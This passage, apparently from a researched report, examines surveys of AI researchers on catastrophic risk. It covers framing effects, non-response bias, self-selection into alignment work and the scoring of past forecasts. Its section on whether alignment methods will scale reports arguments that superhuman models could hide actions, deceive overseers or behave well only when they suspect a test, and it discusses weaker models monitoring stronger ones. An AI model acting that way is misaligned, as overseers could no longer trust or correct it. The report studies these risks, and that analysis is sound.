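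The difference matters for policy. Suppose a pause gave researchers enough time to find the missing ideas in every middling world. Dana's probability of catastrophe would fall from 20% to 6%, but Erik's would fall only to 18%, because most of his risk comes from worlds where extra time wouldn't help. The support for a pause among AE Studio's respondents makes most sense if many of them, like Dana, think the bigger problem is a shortage of time, rather than alignment being unsolvable.

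### The case that current methods will be enough

Part of the case rests on how language models learn. In 2019, leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever understand human values. The dominant method then was trial and error in simulated environments. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. A system could not learn what people care about from those games. Language models instead learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left his safety job, says the result "understands human values fairly innately now".

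The constitution Anthropic uses to train its model Claude can guide the model only if the model already has some idea of what words like "harmless" mean. If more capable models understand people better, that part of alignment should become easier as systems improve.

Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because new models require a lot of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth. He concludes that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

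Researchers also hope to use weaker but aligned models to monitor stronger ones. Dalrymple is optimistic about this, partly because current models are better aligned than he expected. Greenblatt, who is much more worried overall, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

Such a chain can extend further if people catch more of its failures. Suppose each generation of models has a 95% chance of successfully aligning the next, and nobody can repair a failure. After ten generations, the chain has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of still being intact. If people catch and repair nine failures in ten, the chance of success at each step rises to 99.5%, and the chance for the whole chain rises to about 95%. Optimists expect something like the second case, because developers have so far noticed and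 corrected many faults.

### The case that they will not

Pessimists doubt that people will keep noticing failures. Greenblatt says, "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down." Amodei's reason, given in the same article, is that AI systems more powerful than humans can do many more things, including hiding their actions or deceiving people about them. Smooth progress doesn't remove this problem, because models can improve by the same small amount each year and still reach a point where their supervisors can no longer follow their work. After that, the record of failures may look better because people are missing more of them.

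Learning from human writing also has a drawback. Amodei says that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining, and human motivations include ambition and resentment as well as kindness. A model can also understand a value without sharing it, just as a confidence trickster may understand well what a victim cares about.

Paolo Bova, commenting on CaML's first polls, raised the worry that a model's values could change after testing. He argued that partly aligned systems are unlikely to stay as they are if they keep learning while in use. They might work across the economy and often encounter people compromising moral principles for profit, and that experience could shape their values in ways that are hard to predict. Peter McCluskey was more hopeful. He thought research on corrigibility, or accepting correction from humans, had produced a decent outline for keeping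 such systems stable, though a lot would depend on how carefully companies applied it.

Commenters on the second round of CaML's polls disagreed about whether tests can remain useful. Tim Hua suggested that developers could build tests from records of real use, so that even a slightly superhuman model would be unsure whether it was being tested. Another commenter replied that uncertainty might not be enough, because a model could behave differently whenever it saw some chance of a test. Jasmine Brazilek of CaML pointed out that this might not be a problem if models also suspected tests in ordinary use. A model that almost always suspected a test, and behaved well whenever it did, would almost always behave well. The danger would come from rare situations that testers could not imitate convincingly, perhaps including a real chance to take power.

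People can also disagree about how reliable a technique has to be to be good enough. Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible, but said in December 2025 that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to the level society accepts from nuclear reactors. By that standard, even the low end of Dalrymple's estimate, a one-in-twenty chance of extinction, is far too high.

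## How wording and answer format change the number

Researchers can give very different numbers for questions that seem to mean the same thing. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than its content. ESPAI's random assignment makes some of these effects easy to measure.

Changing how a question is asked has moved answers by decades, and in one experiment by a factor of nearly a million. But some changes of wording have no effect. Grace and colleagues found, for instance, that adding an example about bias to ESPAI's definition of safety research did not change how much respondents wanted to prioritize such research.

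### Every task or every occupation

Two ESPAI questions are about when machines will be able to outperform people at everything. The HLMI question covers every task. The "full automation of labor" question is about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In both, respondents are told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

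In every wave, respondents have predicted that machines will be able to do every occupation decades after they can do every task. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. If anything, occupations should come first, because some tasks belong to no occupation. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. They come from Grace and colleagues for the first three waves and from Portfolio.hu for the last.

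| Wave | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Taken literally, the 2024 answers imply that machines will be able to do every task better than people 56 years before they can do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi discussed the 2023 figures and asked whether respondents really expected life to stay fairly normal for two human generations while AI did the AI research better and more cheaply than people. It seemed to thezvi that they had chosen not to think about it too hard.

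Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the answers about occupations may allow for a war or some other setback. The occupation question also came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations.

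If question order is the main cause of the gap, the later date could be the more considered one, since "every task" includes everything a surgeon does and people may not think of surgeons unless prompted. Another ESPAI question gives the earlier date some support. The organisers asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At a constant pace, an area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another twenty. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for every task than to the 93 they gave for every occupation. But this is a projection for a typical area, and machines can't do every task until the slowest area reaches human level.

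A journalist who quotes only one of the dates therefore makes a large choice for the reader. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis, found that the task dates had been far more widely reported. It combined the two sets of answers into a single estimate, partly to make selective quotation harder. The combined estimate does that, but it cannot show which question respondents understood better.

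### A year or a probability

ESPAI also varies the answer format. Half the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take for a milestone to become that likely to have been reached. The other half get three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and give the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each date. Each person keeps the same format throughout the survey.

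Both formats give points on the same curve, which shows the probability of reaching the milestone by a given year. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and average the curves. With a large enough sample, the format should make no difference. In 2023, however, the average curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years for people who supplied the years, and after 34 years for people who supplied the probabilities.

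Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be an accident. One possible reason is that respondents treat the listed dates as the range of reasonable answers. Someone shown 10, 20 and 50 years may see 10 years as "soon" and give it a low probability without thinking much about AI.

The published date of 2047 combines both formats. It would have been about 2040 if everyone had given years, and about 2057 if everyone had given probabilities. The format matters less when comparing survey waves that use the same mix. Even the half of the 2023 sample that gave probabilities expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years expected by the 2022 sample as a whole.

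### Percentages or "1 in X"

The 2023 report of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which Karger and colleagues collected forecasts of threats to humanity, shows a much larger effect, though in college graduates rather than AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, respondents to one version of the question first saw examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the estimates people gave when asked in a different way.

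A drop of six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn an answer of 5% (1 in 20) into 1 in 20 million, which is far less likely than being killed by lightning.

Either format could distort the answer. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is 3,000 times the lightning risk in the example, so a person who thinks in whole numbers can't express a very small chance. In the "1 in X" format, adding a zero makes the risk ten times smaller, and people who aren't used to such numbers may add zeros freely. The examples could also have pulled answers down by suggesting that extinction belongs on a list of very rare events. Respondents saw the examples and the new format together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

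Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that it is hard to believe ESPAI respondents who answered 5% meant a tiny chance. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt they should enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1% and have no obvious reason to enter 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too had meant minuscule numbers. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

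This is a good answer to the claim that respondents rounded up. But if respondents have no settled number in mind, they may construct one from the scale they are given, which could move the median a long way without any rounding.

Grace argues against this too. If thinking about other rare events made people see that the risk was tiny, those who had thought most about AI's effects on society should give lower numbers. In ESPAI, they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. But people who already find the risk plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which weakens the argument. Grace and colleagues add that AI researchers' quantitative training may make them less easily swayed than the college graduates, though they don't rule out a similar effect.

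Grace knew of no other study that had found the effect, and noted that even if it were real, the lower answers would not necessarily be more accurate. The organisers of a future ESPAI could test it by giving a random half of the researchers the "1 in X" format. The test would be more informative if it separated the format from the examples, and if the examples included fairly common events as well as rare ones.

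### Naming a worry or estimating a risk

In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the written answers into 51 categories in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). No single worry dominated, and existential risk, at 3.4%, was about as common as bias or privacy.

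The result partly depends on how the team drew the categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment", meaning loss of agency or meaning through automation, had 1.0%. An answer could be counted in more than one category, up to a limit of three, so these three categories together account for at most 8.4% of answers. That maximum would be close to the share for misinformation, although some respondents whose answers fell in these categories may not have had a catastrophe in mind.

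Even with the narrowest category, the London survey's result doesn't contradict ESPAI, because naming a greatest worry is different from estimating a probability. Someone may worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are almost certain, than about a catastrophe they think unlikely. Every researcher in the London survey could have given a 10% chance of extinction and still named something else as their main worry.

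Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind. People may leave out a danger they would take seriously if someone mentioned it. A question about extinction puts that danger in front of everyone, including people who had never thought about it. Open questions probably understate how many people see some risk, while questions about extinction may overstate how much they think about it.

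O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That conclusion goes further than the answers to the open question support. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the team didn't define, is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but about 95% of them had a different one, so believing that very capable AI is coming doesn't seem to make extinction most people's greatest concern.

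The team also criticises ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and says that asking for probabilities hides the variety of their views. This is partly fair, because answers to the open question included complaints about hype (5.1%) and about the public misunderstanding AI (5.4%), neither of which is among the eleven scenarios that ESPAI respondents were asked to rate. Respondents could add a scenario of their own, but only 115 of 1,345 did. But an open question about worries doesn't measure how likely people think anything is, and for a danger such as extinction even a fairly small probability would matter a lot.

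### Whether the questions presuppose the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 ESPAI after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thinks almost any answers to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He would rather fund careful analysis of each risk than collect guesses from people who haven't done that analysis.

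Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. The AI Impacts FAQ adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Those respondents are less likely to have spent the whole survey thinking about catastrophe, but this doesn't address the complaint about assuming HLMI.

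Respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist for only one of the two kinds of risk question, the one in which they divide 100% among good and bad outcomes for humanity. The extinction questions refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero. The 2023 median was 5% with or without the assumption, which suggests that the assumption didn't produce the headline figure. The comparison isn't clean, however, because the answer formats differed and respondents had been asked to imagine HLMI before they reached the extinction question.

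Dietterich's objection applies more strongly to the version about control. A hurried reader could take the "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and estimate only the chance that it would lead to catastrophe. Someone who puts loss of control at 20% and expects catastrophe in half of such cases should answer 10%, but would then answer 50%. The mean for this version was 3.2 points higher than for the general one, and if each misreading added 40 points, 8% of respondents could account for the whole difference. Nobody has tested whether this happened, though a survey could do so by asking about loss of control and its consequences separately.

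Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it did not say how AI would cause extinction, what the systems could do or when they would be able to do it. Leaving the cause open is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the total probability of extinction from AI, since a list of causes would miss some. But each respondent then imagines their own scenario, so two people who give the same number may have quite different events in mind.

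### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

The extinction questions combine two outcomes, human extinction and disempowerment, in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. A respondent should add the two probabilities. A researcher who gives 1% to extinction and 9% to disempowerment would therefore answer 10%. So would a researcher who gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, despite thinking extinction is nine times as likely as the first researcher does.

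Grace chose the broader wording to include futures in which humanity has effectively ended even if some people are still alive. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she lists the wording's ambiguity among the survey's most serious limitations. She says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers seem to express more concern about issues other than extinction.

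Newspapers have often mentioned extinction and left out disempowerment. According to Scientific American, the headlines of January 2024 were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace warns that this can mislead more than one might expect, because "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. A reader who hears of extinction may think of an engineered virus or a war with machines. Permanent disempowerment could happen much more quietly, for example if governments and companies handed over one decision after another to AI until people could no longer take them back. Policies to prevent extinction might do little to prevent this.

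The word "disempowerment" can also mean different things. In the London survey it meant losing agency or meaning to automation, which some people might consider sad but much less severe than extinction. ESPAI's phrase "similarly permanent and severe" is meant to exclude milder cases, but respondents still have to decide which outcomes are severe enough to count. Separate questions about extinction and disempowerment would remove much of the doubt. If a random group also answered the combined question, the organisers could check whether the separate probabilities add up to the combined one.

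### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

People usually give probabilities like 5% or 10% rather than 7%, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. On the general extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a small shift in opinion would have been enough to double the median by the 2024 wave.

An answer of 50% can be harder to interpret than other answers. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out that some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. Such respondents may not mean that the event is as likely to happen as not.

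Suppose one in ten of the people who answered an extinction question in 2024 wrote 50% because they had no idea. Leaving them out would lower the mean from 18.2% to 14.7%. The median would also drop below 10%, because only 41 of the remaining 90 in every hundred would have given at least 10%. The true share is unknown, and it isn't clear that these people should be left out, since having no idea is not the same as thinking the risk is low. A better survey would let respondents say they don't know, or ask those who write 50% what they meant.

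People who answer 50% because they have no idea would be harder to detect in a survey about whether current alignment techniques will scale than in one about extinction. The typical answer on extinction is well below 50%, so an unusual number of 50% answers would stand out. But 50% is a reasonable estimate for whether the techniques will scale, so people with no idea couldn't be told apart from those who had weighed the evidence and found it balanced. ESPAI's question about whether AI systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions has a similar weakness. One respondent in five chose "even odds", and the answers don't show how many of them were guessing.

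### Forecasting an event or forecasting a vote

Survey results are sometimes reported as answers to a question that respondents weren't asked. This happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters with strong records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, then asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

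The average expert expected 23% of LEAP panellists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute's report first presented such figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. After readers objected in late 2025, it changed the text to describe them as expected shares of panellists.

The two statements can be very far apart. Consider three panellists who all answer 23%:

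- Farah is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". She thinks there is almost no chance that it will be the most popular choice.
- Goran thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does.
- Hana thinks there is a 10% chance of clearly rapid progress, in which case 90% of the panel would choose it. Otherwise she expects about 15.6% to choose it anyway. Her average is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15.6%, or about 23%.

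Only Goran's answer equals his probability that progress will be rapid, because he expects the panel to be unanimous either way. The share of the vote that the others expect also depends on how much they think panellists will disagree once the facts are known.

Another fault of the original wording was that a panellist could choose the rapid scenario as the closest of three without thinking that its events had happened. If AI progress in 2030 falls between the moderate and rapid descriptions, many people may choose "rapid" even though several of its predictions were wrong.

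Asking about a vote is still useful because whether progress was "rapid" is a matter of judgement, and a later poll of the panel gives the forecast a definite result to be scored against. The same method could be used for the claim that an alignment technique has scaled, since experts might disagree about that even after seeing the system at work. But the answer would be a forecast of what experts will believe, and most of them could wrongly believe the technique had worked if the system had learned to hide its faults.

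## Who answers, and who does not

Most researchers who receive one of these surveys do not answer it. ESPAI's response rate was 15% in 2023. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio.hu reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. The University College London team's survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk had a much higher rate, 38%.

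Response rates like ESPAI's are normal for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis that found a median rate of 26% across 199 surveys, but an expected rate of only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. However, a normal rate is not evidence that the people who replied think like the people who didn't. If their views differ, the results have non-response bias.

### Why the response rate does not measure the bias

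When a survey reports an average, its non-response bias is

(share who did not answer) × (average among those who answered − average among those who did not)

The response rate gives only the first factor. If the 96% who did not answer the London survey have the same views as the 4% who did, the second factor is zero, so the bias is too.

A survey with a much higher response rate can be less accurate. Bensinger's survey had a response rate of 38%, and nobody knows whether people who were very worried about AI were more likely to reply. If half the people on the list were very worried, and 50% of them replied but only 26% of the others did, the response rate would be 38%, but very worried people would make up 66% of the replies.

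### The range that needs no assumptions

A higher response rate limits how large the bias can be. The 2024 wave had a response rate of 10%, and 51% of those who answered were "worried", meaning they gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. These worried respondents were 5.1% of everyone invited, so the true share could be anywhere from 5.1%, if none of the other 90% are worried, to 95.1%, if all of them are.

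If a fraction *r* of those invited answer, and a fraction *s* of the answers are "worried", the worried share of everyone invited lies between *rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*). This range is 1 − *r* wide, so inviting more people narrows it only if a larger fraction replies. The width is 90 percentage points for ESPAI in 2024, 85 in 2023, 96 for the London survey and 62 for Bensinger's.

The median is even less constrained. When fewer than half of those invited reply, the people who didn't reply are a majority, and their answers could put the median for the whole group anywhere from 0% to 100%.

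But the ends of the range would require researchers to behave very strangely. For the true share to be 5.1%, every worried researcher invited must have replied, along with only about one in twenty of the rest. A more useful question is how much more likely worried researchers were to reply. If they were *k* times as likely as the others, dividing the odds of 51 to 49 among respondents by *k* gives the odds for everyone invited.

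| How often worried researchers replied, relative to the others | Worried share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 68% |
| Equally often | 51% |
| Twice as often | 34% |
| Three times as often | 26% |
| 19 times as often | 5% |

A commenter on an AI Impacts post did a similar calculation, in which a threefold difference in response rates would cut a figure of 40% to about 20%. The commenter thought even a twofold difference would be surprising for a survey presented as about "progress in AI". Opinions about risk are only one of many things that could affect whether someone answers an email, so it would be odd for them to have such a large effect.

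A much smaller effect would change the median. If worried researchers were just 5% more likely to reply than others, the median for everyone invited would be below 10%.

### Evidence that narrows the range

Non-response can strongly bias the results only if researchers know, or guess, what the survey is about before they decide whether to take it. ESPAI's invitation did not mention risk, although some recipients would have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Each version got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. That is mildly reassuring, but she did not run it as a careful experiment, and a logo could attract some people and put off as many others without changing the total.

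Researchers who found the questions objectionable could also have left partway through. In 2023, about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question; the median answer to that question would still be 5%. Only 73% finished in 2022, so the same argument is much weaker for that survey. Judging by Portfolio.hu's figures, 94% of the respondents in the 2024 analysis answered an extinction question.

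These completion figures leave out some people who looked at the questions and decided not to take part, because AI Impacts counts only people who answered something as respondents. In 2023, another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 were unworried, including them would lower the worried share on the general extinction question only from 47% to 40%.

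Prior interest in AI risk does not explain the 2023 median either. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had at most discussed the subject a few times, so it is unlikely to be why they spent a quarter of an hour on the survey. People who work on AI safety probably did reply more often, and a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. If all of them were worried, removing them would lower the worried share from 47% to about 41%.

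Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. A trait that differs between the two groups can bias the survey's results only if it is also linked to people's answers.

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. However, industry and academia had the same median on extinction, 5%.
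- Women were 66% as common among respondents, and those who replied generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They were only about a tenth of either sample, so the effect on the totals is small.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average researcher. Of those who did, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 58% of all respondents.
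- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as average. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates had a median of 10% on extinction, so a sample with the right number of them would be slightly more worried.

### What the checks cannot exclude

None of these comparisons includes the views of people who did not respond. Two researchers of the same age, sex, region and seniority could have opposite opinions about AI risk, and the one who thinks the subject is silly might be less willing to answer a survey about the future of AI. A person can dismiss the subject without having thought much about it, so looking only at respondents with little prior interest would not reveal that such people are missing.

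Some experts refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 ESPAI because he objected to its questions. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as saying of their survey, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then chose 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did. These three did not expect human-level AI especially late, but they are far too few to show whether non-respondents in general expect it later than respondents do, and people who give in to pressure may differ from those who don't.

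In 2024, ESPAI's organisers included a link where people could say why they were declining, but only 12 did. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down, or long-term risks drawing attention away from other problems. AI Impacts says such refusals could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it thinks this is unlikely. If a tenth of non-respondents refused for reasons like these, none of that tenth were worried, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the worried share would be 46% rather than 51%.

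The evidence therefore makes a share near either end of the 5–95% range very unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate bias. If worried researchers replied one and a half times as often as others, for example, the share would be about 41%. They might instead have replied less often, perhaps because they were tired of the subject or didn't want to help an organisation that studies AI progress.

Better data would be expensive to get. AI Impacts suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. If the organisers chose these people at random and 60% responded, the range for that group would narrow from 90 points to 40, and a comparison with the $50 group would show whether reluctant researchers answer differently. A commenter on a post by Grace (2023) wished for a couple of questions on a big conference's application form, which would reach nearly everyone who attends.

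### Researchers missing from the list

The range above covers only the people who were invited. A survey can also go wrong if its invitation list doesn't represent the field, and even a 100% response rate would not reveal that.

In 2024 the organisers removed respondents they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 of the 2,052 for analysis. If such mistakes were equally common among non-respondents, the response rate among the intended researchers was still about 10%.

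ESPAI's list also leaves people out. It comes from six academic venues, where frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems, have published less and less in recent years. Portfolio.hu reports that the organisers think researchers at these companies are probably underrepresented. The lower response from industry in 2023 may add to the problem, since these researchers could also be less likely to answer when they are on the list.

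It is hard to say which way this moves the results. The matching medians for industry and academia don't show the direction, because "industry" includes people at many companies that have never trained a frontier model. The effect on the headline number may be small. If frontier researchers made up 5% of the field and the sample missed all of them, including them would change the worried share by less than three percentage points.

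The omission is more serious for the question of whether alignment techniques will scale. Researchers at frontier companies can see how techniques perform on models that nobody outside has used, and they may know of failures their employers have not published. They also have money and careers at stake, which could bias their answers. But ESPAI's results could be almost the same whether these researchers thought current techniques were working well or failing.

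### Who chooses to study alignment

Alignment researchers tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than machine-learning authors do. Their work may have taught them how techniques fail. They may also have chosen the work because they were already worried, in which case their estimates come partly from that earlier worry rather than from what they learned. Both could easily be true of the same person.

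ESPAI respondents show a smaller version of this pattern. In 2023, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of extinction of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Here too, people may have thought more about the impacts because they were already concerned.

People interested in the danger can give very high estimates of it even when they were not selected for expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from ESPAI before the event began. The median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents in 2023. The comparison is rough, because the event's question added the word "unimpeded", offered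 ranges instead of asking for a number, and came more than two years later. These differences alone seem unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold gap in the median, so who chose to attend probably contributed too.

People also select themselves out of the field. A survey of people now working on alignment would no longer include an optimist like Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has left his safety job. If optimists leave more often than pessimists, the average estimate rises without anyone changing their mind. (People who decide that the problem is hopeless may leave as well, which would have the opposite effect.)

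Machine-learning authors are not a neutral comparison group either, because someone who believes that AI research could end in human extinction has a good reason not to do it. One commenter on Grace's post argued that researchers with integrity would step back and reconsider. Another replied that quitting changes little, because somebody else takes the job. To the extent that worried people do leave the field or never join it, the machine-learning authors' median risk estimate is lower than it would otherwise be.

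To separate knowledge from prior concern, researchers would need estimates from before people entered the field. A survey could ask students for their probabilities when they start graduate school and every year after that, whether they go into alignment, other AI research or something else. If future alignment researchers already gave 25% as students while their classmates gave 10%, and neither group moved much afterwards, prior concern would explain most of the gap. Prior concern would not explain the gap if both groups began at 10% and only the alignment researchers' estimates rose.

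A lottery would give stronger evidence. Suppose an alignment training programme has more qualified applicants than places and chooses among them at random. When they apply, applicants put the chance of catastrophe at 22% on average, and comparable machine-learning students put it at 10%. Two years later, the average is 26% among those who won a place and still 22% among those who didn't. The initial 12-point difference reflects who applied, and the programme caused the later 4-point difference.

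Even the 4 points might not reflect knowledge, because people who join a worried community could pick up its opinions along with its technical results. The organisers could test this by asking lottery winners and losers to forecast which alignment techniques will fail on the next generation of models. If the winners had learned something about alignment, their forecasts should be more accurate than the losers'. Adopting their colleagues' opinions wouldn't improve their forecasts unless those opinions were right.

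## How well earlier forecasts about AI matched what happened

The outcomes of many AI forecasts are now known. Nearly all of these forecasts concern what AI systems can do, such as their test scores, and none shows whether alignment techniques will keep working on systems people can't check. In recent years forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than overestimated it. But the record is short, and it gives little reason to prefer one person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to another's.

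### The 2016 tasks

In the 2016 wave of ESPAI, respondents estimated when AI could do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to. Patrick Levermore (2023) of the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years, allowing labs one more year to build and announce a system.

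He estimated that the answers implied AI would be able to do about nine of the tasks, and he counted ten. Respondents were less accurate about which tasks these would be. In this selection from his results, the even-odds date is the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

| Task | Even-odds date | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes |
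| Win at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | No |
| Win at *StarCraft* | 2021 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | 2021–22 | No |
| Write good Python code | 2026 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as humans | 2026 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2026 | Yes |

AI had done four of the eight tasks that respondents had given at least an even chance of being done by the end of the period. It had also done six tasks that they expected around 2026. Levermore concludes that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

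The respondents' Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI actually achieved, would also have scored 0.21, but choosing that figure would have required hindsight. Levermore's method also put the respondents at a disadvantage, because he rounded their forecasts down to the nearest probability on the questionnaire. A task given a 10% chance after five years and 50% after ten counted as 10% in between.

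Levermore also scored hypothetical forecasts. If everyone had given dates 1.5 times further away, the score would have been about 0.27, and if the dates had been 1.5 times closer, 0.29. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score was 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is better, at about 0.27, but still worse than the respondents' actual score of 0.21, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first.

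All of this depends on one person's judgement of what AI could do. Levermore judged that AI could not yet beat professional players at all Atari games, but *Atari early* had concluded that a well-resourced lab probably could. Reversing that judgement would raise the score to 0.24. Levermore changed his mind about two tasks soon after publishing, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21, according to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*.

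Scoring the forecasts again would now be much more informative, because the even-odds date has passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. It could also help show which answer format is more accurate. Levermore scored only respondents who had given years. They put even odds on AI writing a top-forty song within ten years, while respondents who had given probabilities put the chance at 27.5%. Those ten years have passed, so the two formats could be compared on this and many other tasks.

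The 2022 and 2023 forecasts are harder to score. The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, independently fine-tune a language model and convincingly imitate a new song by a popular musician. If AI does one of these tasks before 2028, that would be only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because even odds by 2028 allows for earlier dates. The organisers also kept all the 2016 tasks in the questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI had already done them. If Levermore was right about his ten tasks, any forecast that put them after 2023 was too late.

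Some of the longest forecasts in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were about mathematics. Researchers gave even odds that AI could prove theorems good enough for top journals within 22 years, and that it could solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Less than two years after the survey, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are much easier than research, but the result makes a date in the 2040s seem late.

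Older forecasts of human-level AI sometimes erred in the other direction, by expecting it too early. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973, nearly as many expected computers with adult human intelligence in twenty years as in fifty. The twenty-year group was wrong. In the 2012–13 survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2022 machines would do most professions as well as a typical human. This didn't happen, but it hardly counts against a forecast that gave it a 90% chance of not happening.

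### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

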